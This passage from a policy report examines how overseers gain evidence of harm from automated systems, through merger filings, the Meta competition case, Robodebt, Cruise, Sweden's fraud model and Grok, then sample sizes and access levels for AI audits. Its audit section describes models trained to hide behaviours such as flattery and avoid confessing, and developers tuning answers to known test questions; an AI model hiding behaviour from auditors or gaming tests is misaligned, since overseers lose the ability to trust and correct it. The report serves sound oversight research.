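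None of the state laws makes companies wait for the state's approval, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Paul Weiss Discusses California Enactment of Mini-HSR Law* (2026). A state must therefore act within the federal waiting period or sue later. In Colorado, a company that fails to file risks a penalty of up to $10,000 a day. According to Winston & Strawn's *Colorado Becomes Second State to Enact a Broad Premerger Notification Requirement*, the state's attorney general must keep filings confidential but can share them with federal enforcers and with other states that have an equivalent law. Each new state that passes such a law could therefore give the others more information.

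Unlike waivers, these laws can help a state discover a problem, because the state receives a copy of the evidence before anyone there suspects anything, though someone still has to read it.

How much a state agency can see depends on what the company must send. The Washington State Attorney General's Office's *Premerger Notifications* page says that companies based in Washington must send the form and all its attachments, while others need only send the form. The attachments often contain a company's own analysis of its rivals. But the form alone is still useful for sorting filings, since the buyer must describe which of its products compete, or could compete, with those of the company it is buying.

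Sorting matters because agencies receive many filings. Companies reported 260 transactions to the federal agencies in November 2026, about 13 per working day (Robinson, 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*). Suppose a state receives copies of 1,000 filings a year, 10 of which describe mergers that would harm local customers, and its staff can study 100. If they choose at random, they will study one of the harmful mergers on average. If they choose the 100 filings with the clearest local overlaps, and those include eight of the harmful mergers, they will study eight.

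There is little evidence so far on how the state "mini-HSR" laws are working. *State 'mini-HSR' filings place burden on attorney general offices* (Brown, 2026) reported in March 2026 that the influx of documents was causing friction in offices that also had their normal enforcement work. California's law, which is likely to bring in far more filings than Washington's or Colorado's, had not yet taken effect. *Indiana Poised to Become Third State with "Mini-HSR" Regime* (2026), a law firm's article in the National Law Review, reported that the firm had seen no investigations arise from the state filings by January. That was only about six months after the first law took effect, and one firm sees only its own share of deals.

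States became more active against mergers in the first half of 2026. Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026* cites their independent challenges to Nexstar's purchase of Tegna and Paramount's deal for Warner Bros. Discovery. But these were among the most publicised media deals of the period, and attorneys general would have heard about them without a filing. Better evidence that filings help would be a small merger that state officials first noticed in a filing and the federal agencies had let through. Squire Patton Boggs' *A New State of Affairs* suggested that Washington's law might not lead to more challenges but would let the state raise concerns earlier.

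### When the other agency enforces a different law

Competition and data protection authorities sometimes judge the same conduct. In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, decided that Facebook had abused its dominant position by combining data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites with people's Facebook accounts without proper consent. It based this decision partly on a finding that Facebook's terms broke the GDPR. Ireland's data protection authority led on Facebook's GDPR compliance under the one-stop-shop, so the company, now Meta, argued that the Bundeskartellamt was deciding a question outside its remit.

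In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice, or CJEU, ruled in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21) that a competition authority may consider whether conduct breaks the GDPR when it needs to do so to decide whether a company has abused its dominance. It must first check whether a data protection authority or the court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it can't depart from that ruling on the GDPR, although it can still draw its own conclusions under competition law. It must consult the data protection authorities if:

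- it doubts how far an earlier decision reaches;
- they are already examining the same or similar terms;
- nobody has investigated, and it thinks the terms break the GDPR.

Data protection authorities must answer a competition authority within a reasonable time, as Taylor Wessing's *ECJ decision in the Facebook case* (2023) explains. If they don't reply or don't object, the competition authority may continue its investigation.

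The German government told the court that the Bundeskartellamt had contacted the federal, Hamburg and Irish data protection authorities in late 2018, and that none was investigating similar facts or objected. Ireland had by then received complaints about how Facebook used personal data for advertising, so the claim that none was investigating similar facts depends on what counts as similar. Still, the case suggests that an authority with a different mandate may pursue a problem that the specialist authorities have not.

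The consultation takes place in a case already under way, once the competition authority has a suspicion. Its main purpose is to stop two authorities from interpreting the same law differently. The Bundeskartellamt did not depend on it for evidence because it could demand records from Facebook under its own powers.

That is also why the rule on silence worked for the Bundeskartellamt but would do little for the equality body in the hiring case. If a market surveillance authority ignored the equality body's letter, permission to continue without an answer wouldn't help, because the equality body couldn't order the retail chain to produce its records. An authority with its own powers can tolerate a limit as vague as "a reasonable time", because it can decide that it has waited long enough and defend that decision later if the company sues. The equality body's requests fall under an equally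 vague time limit, but it can only keep waiting.

Meta introduced a new accounts centre in 2023 that let people choose whether to link their accounts. It later withdrew its appeal against the Bundeskartellamt's decision, according to the agency's *Proceedings against Meta/Facebook*, and the decision became final in October 2024, more than five and a half years after the agency made it. The consultation took place before the decision, so it did not add to that delay.

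## How have harms from automated systems come to light?

Four well-documented cases show how officials and the public have learned of harm from automated systems: an Australian welfare-debt scheme, a driverless car in San Francisco, a Swedish model that scored people for benefit fraud, and sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok. In the first three, somebody held crucial evidence that a responsible overseer lacked for between ten days and about six years. The Grok images were public from the start, so that case tests what an overseer's access to evidence adds when everybody can already see the harm.

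### Robodebt

Between 2016 and 2019 the Australian government recovered more than A$750 million in supposed welfare debts from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Secret robodebt scandal report made public*. People called the scheme Robodebt because a computer calculated the debts, though it used simple arithmetic and no machine learning.

Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but tax records mostly showed a yearly total. Robodebt spread that total evenly across all 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman claimed benefits for half the year while she had no work, then earned A$13,000 in the other half. Averaging would credit her with earning A$500 each fortnight, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing. The system would calculate that the government had overpaid her, and she would have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips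 from years earlier.

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, had legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law would have to change before the government could use averaging in this way. Another department, Human Services, ran the payments. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that a general manager there knew of the advice but misled Social Services officials in 2015, during work on a submission to Cabinet.

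In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, began investigating the scheme on the office's own initiative. According to the Australian National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), a senior Social Services official left the 2014 advice out of the reply to the Ombudsman's first request for information. In reply to the second, she knowingly made misleading statements, including one about what happened after her department raised concerns with Human Services in 2015.

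Section 9 of the Ombudsman Act 1976 already let the Ombudsman order a department to produce documents, so the office could get the legal advice without another agency's permission. But investigators relied on the departments to tell them honestly what advice existed, and some of the officials who answered had an interest in defending the scheme under investigation.

The missing advice doesn't fully explain the gaps in the Ombudsman's report. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reported that Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, doubted the advice he did receive and later told a Royal Commission that he should have referred Human Services to a tribunal. His office's draft report questioned whether the scheme was lawful, but the final version left those questions out. It identified several flaws without calling the averaging unlawful, according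 to The New Daily's *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman* (2023). The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that the report had given Robodebt "a veneer of legitimacy". Publishing nothing would probably have been better, because the government could cite a critical but incomplete report in the scheme's defence.

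Others had addressed the legal question earlier. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in individual cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level and the department didn't appeal, so the rulings helped almost nobody except the people who had brought the cases. In 2018 a law firm told Social Services in draft advice that the averaging was unlawful, but the department left the advice as a draft.

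A lawsuit ended the scheme. Deanna Amato, represented by Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019, five years after the original advice, the government conceded that the debt was invalid.

The Royal Commission, which could summon witnesses and documents, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and judged that its unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent at the beginning of 2017, according to the Australian Government's *Government Response*. It also found dishonesty and collusion to stop the scheme's lack of legal basis from coming to light, and it was dismayed at how little the Ombudsman's office and other official checks had achieved, as the text in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) shows. So the public could see that Robodebt was hurting people almost three years before the government gave up, but officials had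 hidden the best evidence that the scheme was unlawful.

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which found corrupt conduct by two of them and cleared the other four. The NACC did not refer either of the two for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence. This was partly because a criminal court could not hear key admissions from the NACC's investigation. A body with strong powers to question people can therefore find out what happened without producing enough evidence that prosecutors can use.

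An Act that took effect on 15 February 2025 changed the Ombudsman's powers, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*. Fellows explains in a parliamentary briefing, *Bills Digest No. 22, 2024-25*, that agency heads and their staff must use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman. Mark Dreyfus, then Attorney-General, said the Act would give the Ombudsman "full, free and direct access to records", backed by a new offence. This includes access to agencies' computer systems, unless that would put the records' security at unacceptable risk, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*.

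An investigator can now search a department's files for legal advice instead of trusting the department to send it. This addresses the omission of the 2014 advice quite directly, but it would have done less about Glenn's failure to pursue the doubts he already had.

### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, travelling another 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, according to The Drive's *California suspends Cruise robotaxi operations over risk to public safety*.

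Cruise had the evidence almost immediately, because the car's cameras had recorded it. The next day its staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. According to the DMV's suspension order, published by the state's utilities commission (CPUC, 2023), the video Cruise showed ended at the first stop, and nobody from the company mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV wrote that it had learned of the second movement only from "another government agency". It then asked Cruise for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. A DMV spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the other agency was the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

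Cruise disputed this account, and a spokesperson said it had shared the material proactively and swiftly, according to *Cruise shuts down self driving cars due to California safety concerns*. In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise had hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to play the full video at meetings with regulators. Internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and Cruise's staff had not described the dragging aloud. Whether Cruise offered the DMV's officials the full video is therefore less certain than the order suggests. But the findings support the DMV's more important claim, that Cruise's staff knew about the dragging and didn't tell its officials.

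The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, effective immediately (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise then halted its robotaxis across the country.

The fines came later and were small for a company of its size:

- In June 2024 the utilities commission approved a $112,500 penalty for withholding information about the crash. It shares jurisdiction over driverless cars with the DMV, as the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) noted.
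- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its crash reports had left out the dragging.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

The total was about $2.1 million. Losing the permits must have cost far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

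The DMV did not have all the facts for ten days at most, a very short time compared with the other cases. After NHTSA officials talked to DMV officials, the DMV could act for itself because it was able to demand the video and suspend the permits. It used NHTSA's information as a lead, much as the EU's Court of Justice allowed in the Spanish banks case.

The case was also easy to investigate because the woman survived, emergency crews had found her under the car, and a single video was enough to establish what the car had done.

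### Sweden's fraud-scoring model

Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, used a machine-learning model to choose which benefit claimants to investigate for fraud. The Inspectorate for Social Security, a separate public body that reviews the agency's work, obtained data on the model's results and published a report in 2018. The inspectorate concluded that the model did not ensure equal treatment, according to BABL AI's *Swedish Welfare Agency’s AI System Faces Accusations of Discrimination and Bias*. The insurance agency rejected the conclusion and questioned the analysis. The inspectorate can criticise the agency but can't order it to change a model, so its report had little visible effect.

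Years later, journalists from the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked the insurance agency for data under freedom of information law, but the agency refused. Amnesty International explains that the journalists got data on the results of the agency's fraud investigations only because the inspectorate had previously requested the same data.

The data covered more than 6,000 people whom the model had flagged in 2017 and included their demographic characteristics. In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports (2024) published an analysis supported by eight academic experts. It found that the model selected too many women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a university education, and that people in these groups who had done nothing wrong were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. The journalists had tried six standard statistical tests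 of fairness, according to Computer Weekly.

The second finding matters more to anyone falsely suspected. An agency could defend selecting one group more often if that group committed more fraud, but that wouldn't obviously justify investigating more of the group's innocent members. The analysis is limited because the data were seven years old when the journalists published, and they showed the model's results but not how it worked inside. The insurance agency could have released newer data if it thought they would clear the model.

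The journalists' work led Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, to intervene from June 2025. The insurance agency then discontinued the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. This prevented further harm from the model but did not in itself help people the model had wrongly flagged since 2017.

IMY could have acted much earlier. It could demand the data under the GDPR without going through a lead authority, and the concerns the inspectorate published in 2018 gave it a reason to do so. The journalists' analysis gave it a second reason about six years later, and IMY intervened seven months after that.

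The inspectorate's copy of the data turned out to be more useful than its report. The Swedish insurance agency refused to give journalists the data, but the journalists got it from the inspectorate. There are good reasons for the EU AI Act's rules on deletion and confidentiality, since a leaked file on 6,000 suspected fraudsters could do a lot of damage. But the rules would also make it less likely that material collected by market surveillance authorities under the Act could reach the public this way.

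### Grok

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X found that they could get its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, including sexualised pictures of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate that about 23,000 of the images showed children. The group extrapolated from a sample of public posts, so it needed no records from X.

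The authorities therefore had no trouble detecting the harm. They started within weeks, using quite different powers.

| Authority | Law and powers | Early step in 2026 | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act; binding information requests | Opened investigation, 12 January | Open, with a narrower scope |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act; information requests, interviews, inspections | Opened investigation, 26 January | Undecided |
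| Paris prosecutors | Criminal law; searches and summonses | Searched X's office, 3 February | Investigating judges in charge since May |
| Irish data protection authority | GDPR; information orders, inspections | Opened inquiry, February | Apparently no decision on the images |

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and sent it binding requests for information the week after opening its investigation (Ofcom, 2026). X must answer accurately and completely or face a fine. In what seems to be a separate dispute, a court rejected a challenge by X, Meta and TikTok to Ofcom's demands for data on content moderation, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

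Ofcom's bigger problem was the scope of the Online Safety Act. The Act covers images that users share with each other on X, but Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, which a person can use alone. More access to evidence wouldn't have changed that. Britain's Information Commissioner opened a separate investigation covering both X and its sister company xAI, which develops Grok, because data protection law doesn't have this gap.

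The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. Under the Digital Services Act, X may have had to send the Commission a risk assessment before launching Grok's features, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). According to the fuller announcement reprinted by IT-Online, opening the case also relieved national regulators of their powers over the same suspected breaches, though Ireland's media regulator is associated with the investigation. National regulators therefore can't use the Act to proceed on their own if the Commission is slow.

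The Commission might have spotted the danger earlier. X had already produced three annual reports on the risks of its service, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it was either part of X or closely enough related to it, though X could argue that the law doesn't define a related system very clearly. Either way, anyone who had used X and read the reports could have noticed that they left out its chatbot.

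**French prosecutors** have used the most forceful powers. Police and Europol searched X's Paris office in an existing investigation that also covered Holocaust denial by Grok and the promotion of far-right content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Prosecutors summoned Musk, who owns X, for questioning on 20 April, but he did not attend. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported on 7 May that investigating judges had taken over the case. Prosecutors want the judges to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. French police can seize a computer in Paris without X's cooperation, but they can't easily question someone who stays in the United States.

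The Irish data protection authority is the lead authority for X, so its inquiry covers the use of people's photographs across the EU. Its quickest result in 2026 concerned a different practice, training AI models on information about third parties that X's Grok Bot agent had gathered. X confirmed in November that it had stopped doing this after the authority asked it to, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*.

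### What access added when the harm was public

The clearest gain from access in the Grok case was the discovery of a different fault. While analysing evidence it had gathered, Ofcom found that some accounts could reach pornography on X without proof that the user was an adult. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), this happened only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the fault as soon as Ofcom raised it, and on 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content. Someone outside the company might eventually have found the fault, but nobody seems to have complained about it.

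The public could see the images Grok had made, so access to X's internal evidence matters mainly for proving what its managers knew beforehand, what tests they ran and why the safeguards were so weak. Some of this reached the press without any regulator's involvement. Vergnolle cites a newspaper report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. She also cites a report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, a suspicion an investigator could hardly prove or disprove from public posts.

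Better evidence has not yet produced a reliable remedy. X said in January that it had introduced restrictions, but a Wired investigation found dozens of sexual deepfakes still available on Grok's own website in June, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Reuters also found that Grok would still make sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported.

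This is partly because urgent orders are hard to get. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Ofcom's online safety director explained that an interim court order to disrupt a service requires about as much evidence as a final one (Griffiths, 2026). The letter suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom itself order a company to take interim action in urgent cases. For a harm as visible as this one, that power would probably have helped people sooner than any further right to documents.

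### Gatekeeping, concealment or failure to look

| Case | Who had the evidence first | Overseer that lacked it | What exposed the problem | How long it took | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Department of Social Services | Ombudsman | A lawsuit | 5 years from the legal advice | Concealment |
| Cruise | Cruise | California DMV | Another agency | 10 days at most | Concealment |
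| Swedish model | The insurance agency, then the inspectorate | Data protection authority | Journalists | About 6 years from the inspectorate's report | Failure to look |
| Grok | X's users | None, for the images | Public posts | Days or weeks | Little delay in detection |

In Australia, concealment by the operator, which was the government itself, did the most damage. The Ombudsman's failure to pursue the legal question did almost as much, and a bolder investigator might have exposed the problem in 2017 even without the missing advice. In the Cruise case, silence was almost the only cause. The Swedish insurance agency also resisted disclosure, but Sweden's data protection authority had a public warning and the power to demand the data, so the authority's failure to look seems the better explanation. X's risk reports left Grok out, and the Commission seems not to have pressed X about the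 omission until the images appeared.

Gatekeeping between agencies was not the main cause in any of the four cases. The closest example was in Australia in 2015, when Social Services relied on Human Services for an accurate account of the plan. In two other cases, it helped that a second agency had its own information. NHTSA alerted the DMV, and the Swedish inspectorate's data reached the journalists.

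Four cases can't show that gatekeeping is rare, though, since they are famous because somebody got hold of the evidence.

The hiring software from the earlier example would also be harder to expose in any of these ways. There would be no video and no public posts. A rejected applicant might sue, as Amato did, but one rejection would not reveal a gap between age groups. An outsider could repeat the Swedish journalists' work only if some public body had already collected the applicants' ages and results.

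## What evidence does it take to find harm from an AI system?

A video can show what a driverless car did, but finding bias in hiring software takes the records of hundreds of applicants. An overseer that asks for "all relevant documentation" without knowing which harm it is looking for may get hundreds of pages that don't include the data it needs.

| Harm | Least evidence that would usually reveal it | What falls short |
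|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Outcomes by group, with enough people in each | Complaints; overall accuracy figures |
| Error in one person's case | That person's case file and the log of the decision | Average error rates |
| Unsafe behaviour | Incident reports, plus access to test the system | The provider's account of its safeguards |
| Undisclosed use | A register of systems in use, which somebody checks | Complaints from people who don't know that software judged them |
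| Change after approval | A dated version history, linked to individual decisions | The original test report |

An error in one case is often the easiest harm to show, because an investigator only has to compare the facts recorded in the person's case file with the assumptions recorded in the system's log. One person's payslips could show that their Robodebt debt was false, but not how many other people had false debts.

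For unsafe behaviour, incident reports and test access work best together, because the reports suggest what to test.

New York City's experience shows how hard it is to find undisclosed use of AI. The city's Local Law 144 requires employers that screen applicants with automated tools to commission an annual bias audit and publish a summary. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the city agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144* reports that the agency reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17. A register would help only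 if somebody checked it. The city keeps a list of the AI tools its own departments use, but it relies on them to report themselves, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

### Twenty complaints or 686 people

Discrimination usually takes the most data to find. Suppose a welfare agency screens benefit claims with software, and an equality body suspects that it treats people born abroad worse. Among people who are entitled to the benefit, the software wrongly rejects 10% of those born in the country and 15% of those born abroad. The number of entitled people to compare in each group is

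$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two wrongful-rejection rates and $\bar p$ is their average. The two $z$ values set how often the comparison may go wrong. With 5% two-sided significance, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, and software that treated both groups alike would cause a false alarm one time in twenty. With 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.842, and the comparison would find a real five-point gap four times in five. Putting in the numbers gives

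$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.125 \times 0.875} + 0.842\sqrt{0.09 + 0.1275}\right)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 686$$

The equality body therefore needs 686 entitled people from each group, or 1,372 in all. Bigger gaps take fewer people to detect. Detecting a gap between 10% and 20% takes 199 people per group, while detecting one between 10% and 12% takes 3,841. In the hiring example, detecting a gap between interview rates of 4% and 12% would take about 180 applicants per group, far fewer than the chain has on record.

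Wrongful rejections are harder to count than interviews, because somebody has to read the files and decide who should have been accepted. If 60% of claimants are entitled to the benefit, the equality body needs to read about 2,300 files. At half an hour each, that would take one person about 30 weeks. Reading only the rejected claims would roughly halve the work, but the equality body would have to assume that nearly all the acceptances were correct.

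The extra work can matter a lot, because equal acceptance rates can hide unequal treatment. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) built models that predict whether a person has a high income. They adjusted one so that the rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 0.4 percentage points. Among people who did have high incomes, the rates differed by 32 points.

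Now suppose the equality body has only 20 complaints, all from entitled people, 12 of them born abroad and 8 in the country. We would expect this split from the biased software if the two groups were the same size and equally inclined to complain. But fair software would also produce 12 or more complaints from people born abroad about a quarter of the time. People also aren't equally inclined to complain. If those born abroad were half as likely to complain as everybody else, the biased software would produce about 9 complaints from them and 11 from everybody else, and would look slightly biased in the other direction. Twenty complaints are a good reason to ask for the records, but not a substitute for them.

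The technical manual can't settle the question either. The provider may truthfully report that the software wrongly rejects 11% of entitled people. If a fifth of those people were born abroad, the overall rate would be 11% whether the software wrongly rejects 15% of them and 10% of everyone else, or 11% of both groups. Even if the manual gives separate results by birthplace, the people in the provider's tests may differ from the agency's claimants.

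Some groups are too small for any comparison. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows how to calculate the limit for a given group size. For instance, if a system rejects half of all applicants, a group of four can't provide significant evidence of bias even when the system rejects all four, since that would happen by chance 6% of the time. This makes it hard to find out how software treats a group as narrow as foreign-born older women in one small town.

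A larger sample can make a badly chosen comparison more misleading. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) examined audits of decisions about people in different places that ignore legitimate differences between them. Such an audit wrongly flagged 11% of fair cities at a sample size of 400 and 21% at 1,600, because more data made the harmless differences easier to detect. When the audit correctly allowed for those differences, the false alarm rate stayed near 5%.

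All of these figures are for an equality body that wants fairly strong evidence. If it only wants to know where to look next, and will accept false alarms for one in five fair systems, 394 people per group would be enough.

### What each level of access can reveal

Outcome records show that something is wrong but often not why, and they don't cover failures that haven't happened yet. An overseer may need access to the system itself to explain past failures or find potential ones. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send a system inputs and read its outputs. White-box access adds everything inside the model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. "Outside-the-box" access covers related material such as documents, code, training data and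 the developer's own test results.

Documents are the easiest level of evidence to obtain. An auditor can learn from them what the developer was trying to build, which shortcuts it took and which groups it left out of testing, and can then design better tests. But documents can't show how the system behaves today.

Querying an AI system can reveal harm. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for an informative audit because they produce evidence about the actual system. An auditor could submit pairs of claims that differ only in birthplace. If the software always gives the same answer to the same claim, one pair with different results shows that birthplace can change a decision, but not how often this happens to real claimants. Queries are also weak evidence that a fault is absent, since nobody can try every input. Casper and colleagues warn that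 a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

Outputs with logs show what happened to real people, so they provide the data for the 686-person comparison. A good log also records what information the system used and which version made the decision, but not why the model gave a low score.

With access to a model's weights, an auditor can search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, or retrain it slightly to see whether a dangerous ability returns. The auditor can also check some of the model's reasoning. For example, finding that nothing inside the model distinguished people born abroad from everyone else would be better evidence of equal treatment than any number of reassuring outputs. But the weights don't record who applied or what happened to those applicants.

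Training data can help trace a fault to its source, such as ten years of decisions by prejudiced officials. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used datasets and found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. A skewed dataset suggests a fault but doesn't prove one, because the developer may have corrected for the skew later.

Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests remotely without copying the weights, or work at the developer's offices, much as nuclear inspectors visit plants. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes an intermediate level of access at which outsiders can retrain a model on their own data but don't get full access to its internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that in practice, outsiders who test the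 most advanced models can often only query them, and only if the developer agrees.

### What newer experiments have added

Studies since 2024 have measured how much deeper access helps, and their results are more mixed than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper suggests.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues simulated an auditor who checks people one at a time and stops once there is enough evidence that the gap between men and women is above or below five percentage points. They varied whether the auditor could see the decisions, the probability scores behind them, or the logits, which are the raw numbers the model uses to calculate those scores.

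| True gap in favourable decisions | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 2,349 queries | 2,157 | 708 |
| 17 points | 191 queries | 94 | 77 |

The advantage of deeper access mostly disappeared for wrongful rejections. When the true gap was about eight points, an auditor who saw only decisions reached no conclusion in 70–80% of runs, and seeing scores or logits didn't consistently help. This was partly because the auditor stopped early. An auditor who instead used the records of all 3,362 available people and compared the rates once got the right answer in every run.

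*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how much different kinds of access help an investigator, in a setting where white-box methods ought to be most useful. The researchers trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to avoid confessing. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many openings for the target model to continue. Tools that examined or altered the model's internals all did worse than the best tool, and one reduced success to 22.3%.

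This result doesn't refute Casper and colleagues, because the investigator was one of Anthropic's smaller models and often failed to use good evidence that a tool had found. The best query tools also needed more control than an ordinary chat window gives. Still, the result suggests that more access doesn't automatically lead to more detection. An agency that can't interpret a model's internals would probably gain little from access to them.

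Audit results close to a legal limit can also change because of details that should not matter. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran fairness audits with different numerical settings. This changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts that were statistically too close to call and none of the 43 clearer ones. A regulator that receives a narrow pass should probably ask for the range of uncertainty before closing the case.

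### When nobody recorded the group

The equality body can't compare claimants by birthplace if the agency never asked where they were born. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) notes that British government work on AI fairness identified missing demographic data as a major barrier to finding bias. When this data is missing, auditors often guess a person's demographic group from their name or address.

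Wrong guesses can make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the guess is right 80% of the time, regardless of whether the software rejected the person. Some people born in the country would be labelled as born abroad, and vice versa, so the rates of 10% and 15% would look like 11% and 14%. Confirming that smaller gap would take about 1,900 people per group instead of 686. If the guesses are wrong more often for rejected people, the gap could look either smaller or larger than it is. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) also warns that results from such proxies can differ from results for the real groups.

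Another approach is to calculate which error rates are possible given the available totals. If the software wrongly rejects 11% of entitled people, and a fifth of all entitled people were born abroad, the rate for those born abroad could be anywhere from 0% to 55%. That range is too wide to be useful, but *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) shows how to combine an organisation's own records with outside demographic data to produce estimates or bounds. How much this helps depends on what the two sources have in common.

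Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested whether hiding race and sex labels from several methods of reducing bias changed which method an audit recommended. The recommendation changed in 37% of comparisons, but it changed in 54% when the audit was rerun with complete labels and a new random sample, so missing labels seemed to matter less than ordinary noise. This offers limited reassurance to an equality body without birthplace data, because Tomar still used complete labels to measure the gaps between groups, and such a body can't do that.

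### When the system changes first

Evidence about an AI system can go out of date while two authorities are still corresponding about it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way a year later. Its dated name and the test prompts were unchanged, but its overall pattern of preferences had changed significantly. Its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, though neither this nor any other single change passed the strictest test. Providers gave between zero and six months' notice of changes, while New York City accepts a hiring tool's bias audit for up to a year.

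An auditor who relied on an older model's results could misjudge its replacement. DeepSeek's earlier model funded elite founders only 7 percentage points more often than other founders but gave them about €30,000 more when it did. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would think the bias had mostly gone. However, all the models favoured elite founders in every run, so an outdated audit may still be a good guide to which bias to look for.

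Version histories would help, but outsiders can seldom check them. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine model providers. All nine used version numbers or dates, but only five documented a way to keep using one fixed version. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one described in the provider's safety documents. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to detect changes to a model. They repeatedly requested a single token, roughly a word, and recorded the probabilities the model assigned, which could reveal even one extra step of training. Their method does not show whether a changed model has become more harmful.

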